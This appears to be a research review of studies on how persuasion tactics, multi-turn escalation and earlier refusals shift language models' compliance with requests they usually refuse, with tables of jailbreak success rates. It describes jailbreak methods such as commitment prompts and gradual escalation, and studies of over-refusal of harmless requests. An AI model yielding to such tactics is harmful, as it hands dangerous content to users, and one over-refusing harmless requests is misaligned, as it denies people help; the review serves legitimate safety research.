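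One of the seven principles is commitment, which Cialdini uses to explain the foot-in-the-door effect in people. In the commitment condition, the user first asked an easier question about a related substance, then asked about the target substance once the model had answered. The researchers applied the other principles through the wording of the request, for instance by attributing it to a famous expert or a family member. They paired every persuasive prompt with a control prompt that left the principle out, and tried to match the two in length, tone and context.

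They took candidate substances from US government lists of controlled drugs and chemicals and sorted them into pharmacological categories. In a pilot, they asked the models about every candidate and kept those that the models neither always refused nor always explained. They then picked one target substance from each of six categories. This selection meant that compliance could rise or fall, but it also makes the 47% a poor measure of how often these models grant harmful requests in general. The experiment also can't show whether an earlier concession affects requests that the models always refuse, which probably include the most dangerous ones.

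Three models, six substances, seven principles and two versions of each prompt make 252 combinations. The researchers ran 500 conversations for each, or 126,000 in total.

| Principle | Control | With the principle | Rise in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment (the model has answered an easier question) | 47% | 83% | 36 |
| Unity (the user shares an identity with the model) | 23% | 45% | 22 |
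| Social proof (other people do the same) | 57% | 76% | 19 |
| Authority (an expert is asking) | 25% | 35% | 10 |
| Scarcity (time is short) | 54% | 63% | 9 |
| Liking (the user praises the model) | 19% | 26% | 7 |
| Reciprocity (the user has done the model a favour) | 24% | 31% | 7 |
| All seven | 35.3% | 51.3% | 16 |

Commitment alone accounts for about a third of the overall rise. Without it, the average would be about 12 points.

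The effect appeared in models from more than one company. Compliance rose in all 21 combinations of a model and a principle, and 19 of those increases were statistically significant. Commitment therefore raised compliance in each of the three models, though the authors' summary gives only the pooled size of the rise. Pooled figures can hide large differences. *How Basic Persuasion Can Bypass AI Safeguards*, an article in Knowledge at Wharton, which is published by the business school where several of the authors work, reports that for a single substance, the unity prompt raised Claude Haiku 4.5's compliance from 6% to 66%, nearly three times the pooled rise for that principle.

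The commitment result, a 36-point rise, is too large to be due to chance. Each of the two percentages comes from 9,000 conversations, so the margin of error on the rise is little more than one point. However, those conversations all use a single pair of prompts, filled in for each substance, so a different wording might give a different result.

### Which replies counted as compliance

Newer models often hedge, so Meincke and colleagues rated replies on a three-level scale. A refusal counted as no compliance. A reply that named the ingredients but withheld key details, such as quantities or temperatures, counted as partial compliance, and one that gave a procedure with specific figures counted as full compliance. A language model rated the replies, and its scores correlated at about .73 with those of two human raters.

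Dolan (2026), in *Human psychology tricks can bypass AI safety guardrails*, reports that the human check covered a random sample of 70 conversations. With that sample size, the true correlation could plausibly lie anywhere between .60 and .82. Dolan also writes that the overall rates of 35.3% and 51.3% refer to models that complied "in some capacity". This suggests that partial answers count, so the 83% for commitment may include conversations in which the model didn't give a full procedure.

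Rating errors that were equally common in both conditions would shrink a real difference, so they can't explain the rise. Errors that favour one condition are a bigger concern. The scale measures how specific a reply is, so a confident but wrong procedure would still count as full compliance. A model that has just written one procedure may write its next reply in the same form, even if it hedges, and the added detail could raise the rating from refusal to partial compliance.

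### The earlier study on GPT-4o mini

A year earlier, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2025), in *Call Me A Jerk*, tested the same seven principles on GPT-4o mini, a small model that does not reason before replying. They ran 28,000 conversations in which the target request was either to insult the user or to explain how to make a restricted drug. A second model judged each reply with a yes or no. Across all principles, compliance rose from 33.3% to 72.0%.

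Commitment produced the most extreme result. GPT-4o mini granted direct requests for an insult 18.8% of the time and for information about the drug 0.7% of the time. When it had first granted a milder request of the same kind, it complied with each request in all 1,000 conversations. In another 70,000 conversations with three other insults and two other drugs, the average increase across all principles was smaller, at 28 percentage points, but commitment again raised compliance more reliably than any other principle.

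Meincke and colleagues repeated the experiment on the larger GPT-4o. In 12 of the 49 combinations of a request and a principle, the control prompt already succeeded every time. In another 10, neither prompt ever succeeded. They excluded these 22 combinations and found that compliance in the rest rose from 23% with the control prompt to 33% with the principle. If the excluded combinations count as no change, the average rise is about 6 percentage points.

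The authors conclude that reasoning models are more resistant to persuasion, since the rise was about 39 points on GPT-4o mini and 16 on the three newer models. They acknowledge that one of the earlier requests, the insult, was easier to obtain. The comparison can't isolate the effect of reasoning, because the rating scale and prompts also changed between the studies and all three newer models had reasoning enabled throughout.

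The change of prompts probably hides some of the improvement. Meincke and Shapiro told Dolan that compliance falls sharply when newer models detect a persuasion tactic. The models' written reasoning sometimes included remarks that the user was trying to flatter them. The researchers therefore made their prompts subtler, and the 16-point rise comes from these revised prompts. The original prompts might have worked less well on the newer models, or even backfired.

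### What else changed when the model answered first

For most of the principles, the persuasive prompt differs from its control by a few words. For commitment, the control is the direct request, and the persuasive version adds an exchange before it. That exchange establishes a topic, provides a format for the next answer, and shows the assistant complying. It may also suggest that the user is a chemistry student and supply some facts that the answer needs. All four accounts of why an earlier yes might matter (pattern continuation, an inference about the assistant or situation, useful information, and the model's own position) could therefore explain a rise in compliance.

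In the invented example with permissive and strict assistants, asking for a small favour first sorted conversations by how likely the model was to comply, without raising compliance overall. If sorting explained the 2026 result, 47% would be the average compliance across conversations in which the model answered the easier question and those in which it refused. Compliance after an answer could then reach 83% only if the model answered the easier question in at most 57% of conversations (47 divided by 83). For the drug request in the 2025 study, the limit is 0.7%. A question that a model refuses more than 99% of the time isn't easy, so sorting can't explain the 2025 result. It is unlikely to explain the 2026 result either, unless the models often refused the easier question and the researchers dropped those conversations.

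The reciprocity condition of the 2026 experiment provides a rough test of the information account. The user supplied instructions for a related substance as a favour, then asked about the target. In the example that Meincke and colleagues published, the related substance is the same easier one that the user asks about in the commitment condition. The control and persuasive prompts both included the instructions and differed only in how much effort the user claimed to have made. The models complied with 24% of the control prompts and 31% of the persuasive ones. Both rates were well below the 47% for a direct request, but they should have been well above it if the topic and the information were enough to produce the rise in compliance.

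This comparison is my strongest reason to doubt the information account, but it is not a clean one.

The comparison suggests that the same material has a different effect when it appears in the user's message instead of in an earlier exchange. But the user's instructions may have differed from what the model would have written, and a user who arrives with such notes may look suspicious.

The 2025 study allows a similar comparison, which tests the effect of an earlier turn by itself. In the scarcity control, the user asked for help with an unspecified task, the model agreed, and the user then made the target request. Much like the agree-only women of 1966, the model had expressed only a general willingness to help. It then complied with the drug request 47.9% of the time, against 0.7% when the user asked directly. It complied with the request for an insult 13.2% of the time, slightly below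 the direct rate of 18.8%. An answered opening turn can thus make a large difference or almost none, and in a later experiment on refused requests, an answered warm-up turn lowered compliance.

The wording of a single message could matter just as much. In the 2025 study by Meincke and colleagues, compliance with the drug request ranged from 0.7% to 99.9% across the seven control prompts, none of which used a persuasion principle. The prompt that reached 99.9% had no earlier turn. Many changes could evidently undo GPT-4o mini's refusal of this request, so the jump from 0.7% to 100% is weak evidence that the concession in particular caused it.

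Neither model study tested an unrelated small request like Freedman and Fraser's beauty petition, which still raised agreement to the yard sign. In both, the easier request closely resembled the target, which leaves open whether a concession on one subject makes a model more compliant on another. Testing this would help distinguish the four accounts, which do not all predict the same result.

### The authors' explanation and their warning about rankings

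In their 2025 preprint, Meincke and colleagues write that they don't know exactly why persuasion works on language models. They find it most plausible that models pick this up from human text, in which people defer to experts, return favours and follow through on commitments. Training on human feedback then rewards replies that seem polite and cooperative, which may strengthen the same habits. For commitment, they point to dialogues in which a speaker mentions someone's earlier support and then makes a related request.

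Meincke and Shapiro told Dolan that models were more likely to do something when the user said that a survey of people favoured it, but that a survey of AI systems had no effect. This fits the explanation, because human text contains many examples of people following other people and few of anyone following a survey of AI systems. The experiments did not test the explanation directly, which would require comparing models with different training, such as the same model before and after training on human feedback. The explanation is also too broad to help choose between the four accounts, because a model could learn from human text both to keep commitments and to continue patterns.

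The paper also infers that the susceptibility does not arise from explicit reasoning, because persuasion still worked on models that reasoned first. That is possible, but a model's reasoning might equally lead it to comply, for example if it concludes from the easier question that the user has a legitimate purpose. Reading the written reasoning in the commitment condition might help to distinguish these explanations, although such reasoning does not always reliably show what determined the reply.

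In both studies, Meincke and colleagues warn against using the results to rank the principles, because the size of each effect depends on the prompt they wrote for it. In 2025 they adjusted the prompts separately for each principle to avoid rates near 0% or 100%. Their results for authority and scarcity varied when they tried other models and wordings.

*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the larger study as preregistered (the researchers recorded their plans before collecting the data) and calls commitment the strongest lever. Commitment was the strongest for these prompts, but the direct request succeeded 47% of the time, more often than the persuasive prompts for authority, liking, reciprocity and unity. Those four principles raised compliance only relative to their controls, whose wording had already lowered it below the rate for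 the direct request.

### What happens over fifty replies

Salmani and Lewis (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, followed conversations for up to 51 replies while a simulated user pursued one harmful aim. They tested three open-weight models: GPT-OSS-20B, Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-4-26B. A second copy of the same model played the user, and a fixed safety classifier, Llama Guard 4, labelled each reply safe or unsafe. The simulated user opened by asking either for medical advice that should come from a professional or for information about building weapons.

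Salmani and Lewis measure depth by counting messages from both sides after the opening request, so the assistant's sixth reply is at depth 11 and its 51st is at depth 101. For the short conversations, they had each side write two alternatives at every turn, which produced a tree with 2,048 complete paths to depth 11. They built ten such trees for each model and request. For the long conversations, they sampled 2,500 single paths for each model and request, because a tree to depth 101 would be impossibly large.

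| Model | Request | Safe at the first reply | Safe at the sixth reply | Safe at the 51st reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | Medical | 90% | 46% | 28% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Weapons | 100% | 55% | 38% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Medical | 100% | 43% | 22% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Weapons | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Gemma-4-26B | Medical | 85% | 38% | 15% |
| Gemma-4-26B | Weapons | 100% | 52% | 36% |

The share of safe replies fell in every row. On average, it went from 96% at the first reply to 49% at the sixth and about 30% at the 51st, so most of the decline came early. The starting figures are imprecise because each tree contains only two first replies, so ten trees give only 20 for each model and request. But this imprecision is much too small to explain the later decline.

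Salmani and Lewis call the decline "consistent with a history-dependent process". After a depth of 30 to 40, the classifier rated about half or more of the simulated user's messages safe, yet the assistant's replies continued to become less safe. They argue that if only the latest message mattered, milder messages should have led to safer replies. They suggest that earlier requests, partial concessions and unsafe replies remain in the context and make further compliance more likely.

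Salmani and Lewis acknowledge that this is an interpretation. A message can look harmless in isolation and still serve a harmful aim, especially once the model has begun to help and the user only has to ask it to continue. The classifier might also rate a borderline reply more harshly after a hostile conversation. Even if the history matters, the effect could come from the user's earlier messages as well as the model's replies. Salmani and Lewis did not replace the earlier replies while keeping the rest of the conversation, and they state that their experiments do not isolate a cause.

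Salmani and Lewis's figures count against an extreme version of the own-reply effect, in which a model that gives in once never refuses again. In that version, if the chance of giving in for the first time were the same at every reply, it would have to be about 12.5% for safe replies to fall from 96% to 49% in five steps. By the 51st reply, only about 0.1% of replies would still be safe, compared with the 30% they observed. Either the models often returned to safe replies after a concession, or some conversations were much more resistant than others.

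### More turns also mean more attempts

Wang and colleagues (2024) used the psychologists' term "foot-in-the-door" for gradual escalation with language models, and *Foot-In-The-Door* (2025) likens its approach to the effect that Freedman and Fraser described. *Automating Deception*, a 2025 NeurIPS workshop paper, reports that conversation history raised compliance by up to 32 points in GPT models but hardly affected Gemini 2.5 Flash. *Multi-Turn Jailbreaks Are Simpler Than They Seem* (2025) argues instead that multiple turns work largely like repeated attempts at a single request.

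Repeated attempts could be mistaken for an effect of conversation history. Suppose a model grants a direct request 10% of the time, regardless of what came earlier in the conversation. A user who asks once succeeds 10% of the time, while a user who asks ten times in one conversation has a 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, chance of succeeding at least once. A study comparing the two would report a rise of about 55 percentage points.

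The fair baseline for a ten-turn conversation is ten direct requests, each in a new conversation. If a single direct request succeeds 10% of the time, at least one of the ten will succeed about 65% of the time. If the ten-turn conversation succeeded 80% of the time, the history would account for only 15 points of the 70-point rise over a single request.

Experimenters have to run those extra attempts because they can't calculate the baseline from the average rate alone. Suppose the model grants half of the requests 20% of the time and never grants the other half. The average for a single attempt is again 10%, but at least one of ten attempts succeeds for only about 45% of the requests. A researcher who applied the 10% average to every request would get a baseline of 65% and underestimate the effect of history by 20 points.

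The objection does not apply to the commitment result of Meincke and colleagues, because the user made the target request only once in each condition. It also does not explain the decline that Salmani and Lewis found, because they measured the share of safe replies at each depth, not the share of conversations with at least one unsafe reply. If every reply were an independent response to the same request, the share of safe replies would have stayed near 96%.

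But a persistent user also learns from refusals. By the sixth reply, the simulated user may have found a wording that works better than the opening request and might work equally well in a new conversation. A fair baseline for long conversations should therefore allow the same number of attempts and the same freedom to reword the request, but start each attempt in a new conversation.

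## Whether an earlier refusal also sets a precedent

If models tend to stay consistent with their earlier replies, a refusal should make later refusals more likely. A user who asks for too much, gets a refusal and then asks for less should be less likely to get help than a user who starts with the smaller request. People show the opposite pattern, called the door-in-the-face effect, in which refusing a large request makes them more likely to agree to a smaller one.

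Refused requests can distinguish between two explanations of a model's compliance. The model might respond to persuasion as people do because it learned from human text, or it might continue in the manner of its earlier replies. Both explanations predict more compliance after the model grants a request. After it refuses one, compliance should rise under the first explanation and fall under the second.

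In the invented example with permissive and strict assistants, refusing a large harmful request lowers the probability of the permissive type from 10% to 2.2%. Predicted compliance with the small request drops only from 54.5% to 51.0%, because the strict type was already the likely one. Inference about the kind of assistant therefore leads to a slight fall in this example, and with only these two types it can't produce a rise. Pattern continuation could produce a larger fall, since the context now contains a request followed by a refusal.

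### The effect in people

Robert Cialdini and colleagues demonstrated the technique in 1975. They asked people to counsel young offenders for two hours a week over two years. When people refused, the experimenters asked them to accompany young offenders on a one-day trip to the zoo, and 50% agreed. Among people who heard the zoo request alone, 16.7% agreed. In another group, the experimenters described the counselling but asked only for the zoo trip, and 25% agreed, so hearing about a bigger favour does not explain most of the rise.

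A preregistered replication found the effect again in 2021, but it is usually much smaller than in the original study. The original result corresponds to a correlation of about .35, while meta-analyses give values between .07 and .15. The technique works best for a good cause and when the same person makes both requests without a delay. An outrageous opening request can lower agreement below the control group's.

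Psychologists still disagree about the cause. Cialdini argues that when the requester concedes by asking for less, the other person feels obliged to reciprocate. Others point to guilt about refusing the first request, a sense of duty to help, or a contrast that makes the second request look modest.

In Snyder and Cunningham's telephone experiment, turning down a long survey made people less willing to answer a shorter one. This may be because the door-in-the-face effect requires both requests to come from the same requester, and the shorter survey came from a different organisation, which had made no concession. A chat with a language model meets most of the conditions for the effect in humans, though the requests often don't serve a good cause.

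### Nine models and four kinds of conversation

Til Jordan's *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* tested the technique on five of Anthropic's Claude models, two OpenAI models and two Google models. Earlier studies had mostly described the retreat from a large request to a smaller one within a single message, so the model never actually refused. Jordan made the large request first, kept each model's own reply in the context, and then made the smaller request.

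The requests were not dangerous. Each of the 60 small ones asked for an unfavourable judgement about some type of real institution, as a matter of opinion. The larger version asked the model to rank every institution of that type, declare the ranking objectively correct and insult anyone who disagreed. Every conversation ended with the same small request, word for word, and differed only in what came before it:

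- nothing (the direct request);
- the larger version of the same request;
- a warm-up turn, here a neutral factual question about the same type of institution;
- a large request from another item, on an unrelated topic.

Jordan ran each item ten times per model in each condition, for a total of 5,400 conversations per condition. The items were requests that Opus 5 had refused in at least one of four direct trials. Jordan measured direct compliance again in new trials because some of those refusals had happened by chance, so using the original trials as the baseline would have made any later condition appear to increase compliance. Two judge models from companies other than the tested model's evaluated only the final request and reply. A reply counted as compliance only if both judges classified it that way.

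| Model | Direct request | After a warm-up turn | After a larger version, usually refused | After an unrelated large request, usually refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 29.3% | 10.8% | 65.8% | 44.0% |
| Opus 4.5 | 6.5% | 0.3% | 32.3% | 16.3% |
| Sonnet 5 | 20.3% | 4.7% | 37.0% | 13.5% |
| Opus 4.8 | 3.7% | 0.0% | 17.3% | 3.7% |
| GPT-5 mini | 46.0% | 11.5% | 51.2% | 33.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 14.2% | 3.7% | 12.0% | 2.0% |
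| GPT-5.6 Sol | 58.8% | 41.0% | 43.3% | 35.3% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 29.8% | 0.3% | 13.8% | 0.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.7% | 0.7% | 1.7% | 0.3% |

The last column comes from a separate comparison, whose direct rates differ from the ones shown by at most 2.1 points.

Neither prediction holds for models in general. Making a larger request first raised compliance by 36.5 points on Opus 5, slightly more than in Cialdini's original experiment, and by 14 to 26 points on three other Claude models. It lowered compliance by 15.5 points on GPT-5.6 Sol, 16.0 on Haiku 4.5 and 23.0 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The changes on GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash were not statistically significant.

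Baseline compliance does not explain the split, because Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro complied with direct requests at similar rates, yet their compliance changed in opposite directions on the same 60 items. Size does not explain it either, because both the small Haiku 4.5 and the leading OpenAI and Google models became less compliant. The models divide roughly by company, which suggests that differences in post-training matter, but the experiment can't identify which ones.

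### Falls that a harmless question also produced

The warm-up turn lowered compliance on all nine models, by 17.8 points in the pooled estimate. The drop was significant on seven. The other two, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.8, complied with so few direct requests that their compliance had little room to fall.

None of the four accounts of why an earlier yes might matter predicted a fall. Perhaps a neutral factual answer sets a sober tone that makes an unsupported verdict seem out of place. The fall may be specific to these items, since warm-up turns had no clear effect when Jordan used requests from public benchmarks.

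The warm-up results also weaken the case that refusals set a precedent. Haiku 4.5 complied 13.8% of the time after the larger request, but only 0.3% of the time after the warm-up, a harmless question that it had answered. The rates were 1.7% and 0.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 43.3% and 41.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Compliance was not lower after the larger request than after the warm-up on any model. Any earlier exchange on the topic could therefore explain the drops in compliance on these three models, without any contribution from the refusal.

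Jordan warns against using the warm-up as the baseline, because that would change the conclusion on five of the nine models. The warning is right if the question is whether a user gains by making a larger request first, since the alternative is to ask directly. But comparisons with the direct request and with the warm-up both matter when testing whether the refusal itself causes any gain.

The unrelated requests come closer to testing a general precedent. Refusing one lowered later compliance by 12 to 31 points on five models, raised it on Opus 5 and Opus 4.5, and made no significant difference on the other two. But compliance was clearly lower than after the warm-up turn only on GPT-5.6 Sol, by about 6 points. The user had also changed the subject, and Jordan points out that the design lacks a harmless question on an unrelated topic, which would show how much that change contributes.

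### Why a related refusal did better than an unrelated one

Every model complied with the small request more often when the conversation opened with a larger version of it than when it opened with an unrelated large request. The gap ranged from 0.7 points on Gemini 3.1 Pro to 22.8 on Sonnet 5 and was significant on seven models. Both conditions used the same 60 large requests, and each model refused them about equally often in both. The difference must therefore come from how the opening request relates to the small one.

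Jordan attributes the gap to the concession. When the large request concerns the same institutions, the small request is clearly a retreat from it, and models may have learned from human text that a retreat deserves some reward. This fits the 1975 experiment, where the effect also depended on a concession. Part of the gap could also arise because changing the subject after a refusal makes a model more cautious.

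Partial answers are another possible cause, especially on Opus 5. The judges scored its reply to the larger request as an outright refusal in only 57.5% of conversations. In many of the others, it had already supplied some or all of the ranking, so granting the small request meant giving little more. Opus 5 granted the small request 42.3% of the time after an outright refusal, compared with 97% to 98% otherwise. About three fifths of its successes therefore came from conversations that look more like foot-in-the-door than door-in-the-face.

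When the partial answers are left out, the rate is 42.3%, still 13 points above the direct rate of 29.3%. This comparison understates the rise, because the items whose larger version Opus 5 refuses outright seem to be ones it also grants less often when asked directly. Comparing each item with itself gives a rise of 27 to 34 points, depending on how the average weights the items. Outright refusals were much more common on the other Claude models, and leaving out the conversations without one changed their results by no more than half a point.

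### Requests for something usable

The gain disappeared when Jordan used requests that models refuse in practice. Jordan gave each of 7,664 prompts from ten public benchmarks to six of the models, then retried the refused prompts four more times, except those in the openly harmful category. The second experiment used only prompts that a model sometimes refused and sometimes answered, because only on these could compliance either rise or fall. This left between 9 and 144 requests per model, with one conversation for each request in each condition.

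No model complied significantly more often after a larger request. Opus 5's compliance rate fell by 13.3 points, though with only 30 requests the margin of error runs from a fall of 33 points to a rise of 7. That range is too wide to establish a fall, but it rules out a rise close to the 36.5 points seen on the opinion requests. When the model had refused the larger request, compliance fell by 16 points on Gemini 3.1 Pro and 28 on Gemini 3 Flash. These two falls are the study's best evidence that a refusal sets a precedent, because warm-up turns did not generally lower compliance on these requests.

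Jordan attributes the difference to the type of request. Most refused benchmark requests were for something usable, such as instructions, code or a message to send, whereas the opinion requests were only for a judgement. To test this explanation, Jordan had 265 refused requests for usable content each rewritten as a request for an explanation of the same topic. The model complied with 263 of the rewritten requests in all four direct trials. If the rewriting had made no difference, about 29 would have been expected by chance.

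This shows convincingly that the models' refusals depended on what they would have to produce. It is weaker evidence about the door-in-the-face effect, because the rewritten requests had no earlier turns and always succeeded, so an earlier refusal could not have increased compliance further. Jordan also did not test rewritten requests that still asked for usable content, so some of the increase in compliance could come from milder wording.

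In a smaller comparison across six models, asking for more first raised compliance by 20.5 points on requests for a judgement or explanation and lowered it by 11.7 points on requests for usable content. Each condition had only one conversation, so these figures are a better guide to the direction of the effect than to its size. When Jordan pooled all 39 suitable requests for explanations, the rise was only 6.4 points and could easily be chance. The type of request also can't be the whole explanation, because Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro all complied less on the opinion items after a larger request, although those items didn't ask for usable content.

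### The scope of a refusal

Jordan proposes that a model continues to follow the policy it stated in its refusal, but only where that policy applies. A model that declines to rank a whole industry because it lacks the evidence to call any ranking objective can still offer a hedged opinion about one company without contradicting itself. If it declines to write harmful instructions because such instructions are wrong, the same objection applies to a shorter version. On this reading, a refusal does set a precedent, and a smaller request succeeds only when the reason given for the refusal doesn't apply to it.

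The refusals fit this description. Two coders, both instances of Claude, read one direct refusal for each of the 60 opinion items. Both attributed the refusal to a lack of knowledge for 53 items and to a moral objection for none. Another coder read 20 benchmark refusals and classed them all as moral objections. The technique therefore worked on Opus 5 when the refusals concerned knowledge, but not when they concerned morality.

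But the two sets of requests also differ in topic, wording and what the models would have to produce. Before the main experiment, Jordan had registered a more specific prediction that Opus 5's responses would change on items it refused for lack of knowledge but not on items it refused on moral grounds. The opinion set contained no clear moral refusals, so that prediction remains untested.

The differences between models are a bigger problem for the proposal. On every model, the small request was a retreat from a claim of objectivity, yet it succeeded more often on Opus 5 and almost never on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The proposal could explain this if Gemini's refusals were broader, but unless someone measures their scope beforehand, it can explain almost any result. It also doesn't explain why Opus 5 became more compliant after an *unrelated* refusal, which should have no bearing on the new request.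 Jordan suggests a contrast effect for that result, and treats each model family's general response to a refusal as a separate component.

Some refusals ended with an offer to do something smaller. Models complied with the later request more often when the offer covered it, but the association disappeared once Jordan accounted for the content requested and whether the model had really refused the larger version. No model complied with a request for usable content after such an offer, but there were only five cases. None of the replies in the main experiment mentioned a persuasion tactic, which is some evidence against the idea that the technique backfires because models detect it, though a model could detect it without saying so.

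Jordan proposes inserting the same refusal with and without an offer. Inserting narrow and broad refusals in the same way would test the idea of scope more directly. So far, a single author has inferred the mechanism from behaviour, using one family of English-language requests. Eight of the nine models can change without notice, so the figures describe the versions available in August 2026.

Both studies tested GPT-5 mini. Jordan's retreat raised compliance by an insignificant 5.2 points, while Meincke and colleagues' commitment prompts raised it by 33 points.

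### Conversations that open with a refusal

The most striking evidence that a refusal sets a precedent is observational. In *Multi-lingual Multi-turn Automated Red Teaming for LLMs*, Singhania, Dupuy and colleagues (2025) had a language model play a hostile user for five turns against six chat models in seven languages. In 54.7% of conversations, at least one reply was unsafe. Among the 29% of conversations that opened with a refusal, 6.6% had an unsafe reply, which implies about 74% for the rest. Singhania and colleagues attribute the difference to the refusal staying in the context until the end of the conversation, which makes an unsafe reply harder to obtain.

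Selection could also produce this gap, because models refuse some topics more readily than others. Suppose a model refuses every opening request on 29% of topics, and each of its four later replies on those topics has a 1.7% chance of being unsafe, regardless of what happened earlier. About 6.6% of the conversations that open with a refusal will then contain an unsafe reply, even though the refusals had no influence on the later replies.

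The data show signs of such selection. Models refused 49% of the opening requests from a public benchmark but only 12% of those written by experienced testers, so the refused openings were often blunter requests. Pooling models with different levels of caution could widen the gap further, but it can't account for all of it, because on Llama-3.1-8B alone the rate of unsafe conversations was 40.6% overall and 8.2% after a refusal.

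The counting method also makes conversations that open with a refusal look safer. Singhania and colleagues counted a conversation as unsafe if any of its five replies was unsafe. A refusal can't be unsafe, so a conversation that opens with one has only four chances to be counted. For the four larger models in English, 21% of conversations had an unsafe first reply and 36% had an unsafe reply by the fifth turn, so more than half of the unsafe conversations were already unsafe at the first reply.

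A newer benchmark, *Useless but Safe?* (Zheng, Morgan and colleagues, 2026), reports that a cautious first reply gives almost no lasting protection. It tested fourteen models with simulated users who had innocent purposes for requests that sounded harmful. When the user explained the purpose at some point, conversations ended with similar harm scores, between 3.0 and 3.3 on a five-point scale, whether the first reply had given none, some or most of the useful information. A safer first reply did predict a safer conversation in the paper's statistical model, but part of that association is automatic, because a conversation's score is that of its worst reply, which may be the first.

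In Zheng and colleagues' study, conversations that opened with a flat refusal stayed unhelpful when the user gave no explanation, and users who only protested got less useful replies than average. This looks like a precedent that lasts until the user gives a reason to abandon it. But the same pattern would be expected if the conversation history had no effect, because an unchanged request tends to get the same answer. The study did not vary the first reply independently of the request, so its results can't be used to tell which explanation is right.

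### Refusals inserted by the experimenter

Inserting the refusal removes the selection problem, because researchers can then test the same requests with and without it. In *Jailbreak and Guard Aligned Language Models with Only Few In-Context Demonstrations*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2023) began the context with one or two exchanges in which the assistant refused a harmful request. They then sent harmful requests that automated methods had reworded to get past refusal training.

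Inserting refusals lowered compliance, but by very different amounts. With two inserted refusals, Vicuna-7B's rate fell from 60% to 4% on one set of reworded requests but only from 59% to 48% on another. On the second set, Llama-2's rate fell from 26% to 2% and GPT-4's from 20% to 2%. When the requests were reworded to account for the inserted refusals, average compliance across three models still fell from 65% to 40%. A safety reminder in the system prompt had a weaker effect in nearly every comparison.

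These results are the clearest evidence that refusals in the context can cause further refusals. However, the models are old, and only Vicuna had written the refusals inserted into the context. The experiments also lacked a control with harmless exchanges of the same length. Given Jordan's warm-up results, an ordinary question and answer might have lowered compliance too.

Wei and colleagues explain the effect with a model much like the invented example. They treat a chat model as a mixture of a harmful and a safe source of text, with weight λ on the harmful one. Each refusal is at least e^Δ times as probable from the safe source as from the harmful one. To bring the expected harm of the next reply within ε of the safe source's level, it is enough to insert

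k ≥ (1/Δ) × (ln 2 + ln(1/(1 − λ)) + ln(1/ε))

refusals. If the model is already mostly safe, λ is small and the middle term almost disappears, so a few refusals suffice. In the invented example, a single refused large request lowers predicted compliance with another one from 9.8% to 3.7%.

The derivation assumes that the earlier conversation changes only the weight on each source, not what either source would write. Under that assumption, a refusal can only make the model more cautious, so the derivation can't explain Opus 5, whose compliance rose after an unrelated refusal. A fuller account would need at least one more kind of assistant, perhaps one that refuses extreme requests and answers moderate ones freely.

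Inserted refusals could also make a model turn down harmless requests. Wei and colleagues found almost no loss on general tests of language ability, but those tests contain few requests that merely sound dangerous. Kim and Kim (2026) studied such requests in *Refuse without Refusal*. They split typical refusals into a stock statement, such as an apology and a declaration that the assistant can't help, and the reason that follows. They trained models on examples with both parts or only one.

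Llama-3.1-8B answered about 40% of harmless but alarming-sounding questions after training on the full refusals. Training on the reasons alone raised this to 71% on one test and 60% on another, while compliance with harmful requests stayed at 6% or below. Reasons that named the objectionable action produced rates of 80% and 72%, compared with 66% and 60% for vague reasons. Kim and Kim report that leaving out the stock statement also helped when the examples were placed in the context, without further training. A refusal without a reason apparently leads the model to refuse requests that only resemble the original, while a stated reason limits this effect, as one would expect from Jordan's idea of scope.

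## Is it the model's own reply that matters, or the rest of the conversation?

On factual questions and moral dilemmas, models hold to an answer more firmly when the conversation presents it as their own. In one experiment, the effect disappeared when the experimenters attributed the same answer to another model. It is still unclear whether the effect extends to harmful requests, because the main studies of escalation did not alter the models' replies.

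### Separating the reply from the request before it

Measuring the own-reply effect takes two conversations with the same user turns but different assistant turns. Write u₁ for the opening request, a₁ for the model's reply, u₂ for the target request, and r for a reply that the experimenter puts in place of a₁. If P is the compliance rate at the end of a conversation, the rise over the direct request splits into two parts:

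P(u₁, a₁, u₂) − P(u₂) = [P(u₁, r, u₂) − P(u₂)] + [P(u₁, a₁, u₂) − P(u₁, r, u₂)].

The last bracket is the own-reply effect, and the one before it is the effect of the rest of the opening exchange, including the user's first message. In Meincke and colleagues' commitment experiment, the two effects add up to 36 points, but nobody has measured either one separately. The own-reply effect could even be larger than 36 points, because an opening exchange can lower compliance, as harmless warm-up turns did in Jordan's main experiment.

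The own-reply effect also depends on what replaces the model's reply. In the invented example with permissive and strict assistants, predicted compliance is 15.6% after a granted request, 9.8% after a placeholder that carries no information, and 2.9% after a refusal. The effect is therefore 5.8 points relative to the placeholder and 12.7 points relative to the refusal. Both figures are correct, but researchers who report only one should state which replacement they used.

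An earlier yes might matter because it sets a pattern that the model continues, suggests something about the assistant or the situation, provides useful information, or states the model's own position. Each way of changing the reply is relevant to different explanations.

| Change to the earlier reply | What the accounts predict for later compliance | What researchers have tested |
|---|---|---|
| Delete it or insert a neutral placeholder | All four predict a fall, so the change can't separate them | Quality of ordinary answers |
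| Replace it with a refusal | All four predict a fall, and all but the information account predict a larger one than with a placeholder | Refusals added before a harmful request, but not in place of a concession |
| Move its information into the user's message | The information account predicts no change and the others a fall | A rough comparison in the persuasion experiments |
| Keep the words but credit them to someone else | The own-position account predicts that the effect disappears, and the information account that it stays | Factual answers and moral judgements |

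Existing studies of harmful requests have not made the most informative comparisons. An experiment could test commitment directly by keeping a real concession word for word and changing only its stated author.

A user's second message often builds on the model's first reply, so it may make no sense if that reply is removed. The model might then refuse or ask for clarification only because the message is unclear. Jordan's design avoids this problem by ending every conversation with the same self-contained request.

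### Showing or hiding a first answer

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, came close to a clean test of this question on a harmless task. They asked Gemma 3 12B, a small open-weight model from Google, which of two latitudes belonged to a given city. In a second prompt, they repeated the question, either showed or masked the model's first answer, and asked for a final answer. They also included advice, supposedly from another language model, that agreed with the first answer, contradicted it or was blank.

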